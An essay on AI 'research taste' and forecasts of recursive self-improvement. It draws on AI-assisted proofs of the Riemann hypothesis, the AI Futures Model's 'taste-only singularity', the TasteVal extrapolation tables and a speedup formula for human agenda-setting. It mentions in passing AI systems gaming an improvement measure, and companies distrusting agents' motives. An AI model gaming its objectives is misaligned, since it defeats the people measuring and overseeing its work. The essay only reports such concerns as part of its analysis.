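On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and generations of specialists had failed to prove it. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that about a month earlier, an AI had solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours.

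These proofs are good evidence that an AI can choose an approach well without a career as long as a human's. Anyone working on a hard proof must repeatedly decide which intermediate claims to attempt and which to abandon, much as an experimenter does. But experience did contribute to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In an account by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A system that can check its steps quickly can also make many bad choices and still finish a proof, so a finished proof doesn't show how good each choice was.

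The proof provides no evidence about problem choice, because Bernhard Riemann posed the question in 1859 and by 2026 every mathematician knew it was important. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current AI systems "can ask powerful questions". The mathematician Terence Tao said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people can now generate thousands of theories about a scientific problem, and that the work is to verify and evaluate them. He thinks AI excels at breadth and people at depth.

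Checking whether a theory is correct also takes much less time than finding out whether it was worth having. In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discusses conceptual breakthroughs that take as long as a century to verify. A proof checker could confirm a theorem in a new field on the day somebody writes it, but it can't predict whether mathematicians will still use that field in a hundred years.

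### Patel's change of mind

Patel accepts that AI has progressed much further in proving things than in creating new theories, but thinks this gap matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about a conjecture largely because work on it may lead to new concepts, and inventing group theory mattered far more than settling any one puzzle about points in a plane. AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. In November 2026 Patel therefore expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

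Patel now thinks that AI research can be automated before continual learning is solved, because so much of the research is easy to check, and that the automated researchers would then supply the missing abilities. He hasn't concluded that models can already learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

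Cindy Wu objects that the hard part of AI research is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can improve without gaming it. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

The history of AI supports Wu's side more than this reply suggests. O'Neill gave the panel the example of Alec Radford, who worked on predicting the next piece of text in a large collection when DeepMind hoped to reach general intelligence through games. Somebody had to decide that predicting text was worth pursuing before it came to look like an obvious measure of progress. O'Neill doesn't think optimisation led to that decision, and said nobody knows whether AI could make another like it. Patel's argument works best while the existing measures remain the right ones.

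### How taste enters a forecast

The AI Futures Model, built by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, simulates how quickly AI could speed up its own development. In the model, once AI has fully automated coding, the pace depends heavily on how fast research taste improves. Better taste yields more progress from the same computing power, and that progress produces models with even better taste.

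This loop can speed up or die away. Suppose AI research becomes twice as fast each time the models' taste improves by a certain amount, and that the first such improvement takes 12 months. If each further improvement needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and the third 6.75 months. The total time approaches

12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months

however many improvements one adds. If each improvement needs 2.5 times as much research, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity when better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. In practice something would end the acceleration, such as reaching the best taste that is possible.

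Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal results into this model. They measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model a single score. In Kokotajlo's own settings from August 2026, taste doubled about every 8 points on the index. On TasteVal, it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. With that one change, the results of 10,000 simulations shifted considerably:

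| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so their data are also compatible with Kokotajlo's original 8. They assume that the recent trend continues, and that taste improves as fast in research at the largest AI companies as it does on small tasks with quick, reliable scores. They also assume that the parts of taste they didn't measure, including problem choice, improve just as fast. The last assumption looks weakest, because the newest models have improved so little at choosing questions in political science. If problem choice improves more slowly, the figures are upper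 bounds.

They also tried a second model, from *The economics of recursive self-improvement* by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, AI progress sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises effective research effort by more than about 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 0.09, but they leave out taste. A doubling every 4.6 points increases the effective computing available for experiments by

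ln 2/4.6 ≈ 0.151

per point. This counts only towards the share of research spending that goes on experiments directed by AI. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for another uncertain quantity, the return to better researchers. If a third of the spending still goes to people, it does so only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The result therefore depends on how much of the research people still direct, as well as on how good the models' taste is.

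Forecasters who study the same evidence still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%.

### If people keep setting the agenda

People still seem to decide what to study. METR's 2026 risk assessment, which Kanke cites, found no sign that agents decide the research agenda or budget at any of the four leading AI laboratories it covered. This doesn't prove that the agents would choose badly. A company might keep such decisions with people because someone has to answer for them, or because it doesn't trust the agents' motives.

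The same companies have handed a lot of other work to AI. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

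Anthropic argues that its progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good research taste. Ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people spend their time setting directions, which is a small share of the work, each of them can steer far more research than before.

A simple formula shows how far this could go. If setting directions is a share h of the work and AI makes the rest s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

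1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Anthropic puts the share of research time that people spend choosing directions, h, in single digits. If h is 5%, making everything else ten times as fast makes research about seven times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, research would be at most 20 times as fast, because people would still take as long to choose directions. The real limit may be lower, since experiments also need computing power, or higher if AI helps people choose faster.

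Human taste would therefore allow a large acceleration but also limit it, and good judgment would become more valuable as the rest of the work became easier. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects such a shift in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He thinks models will be superhuman at engineering within a few years, which will make experiments much easier to run but won't make the models themselves very different in kind. Good ideas could then be worth much more than the skill to carry them out.
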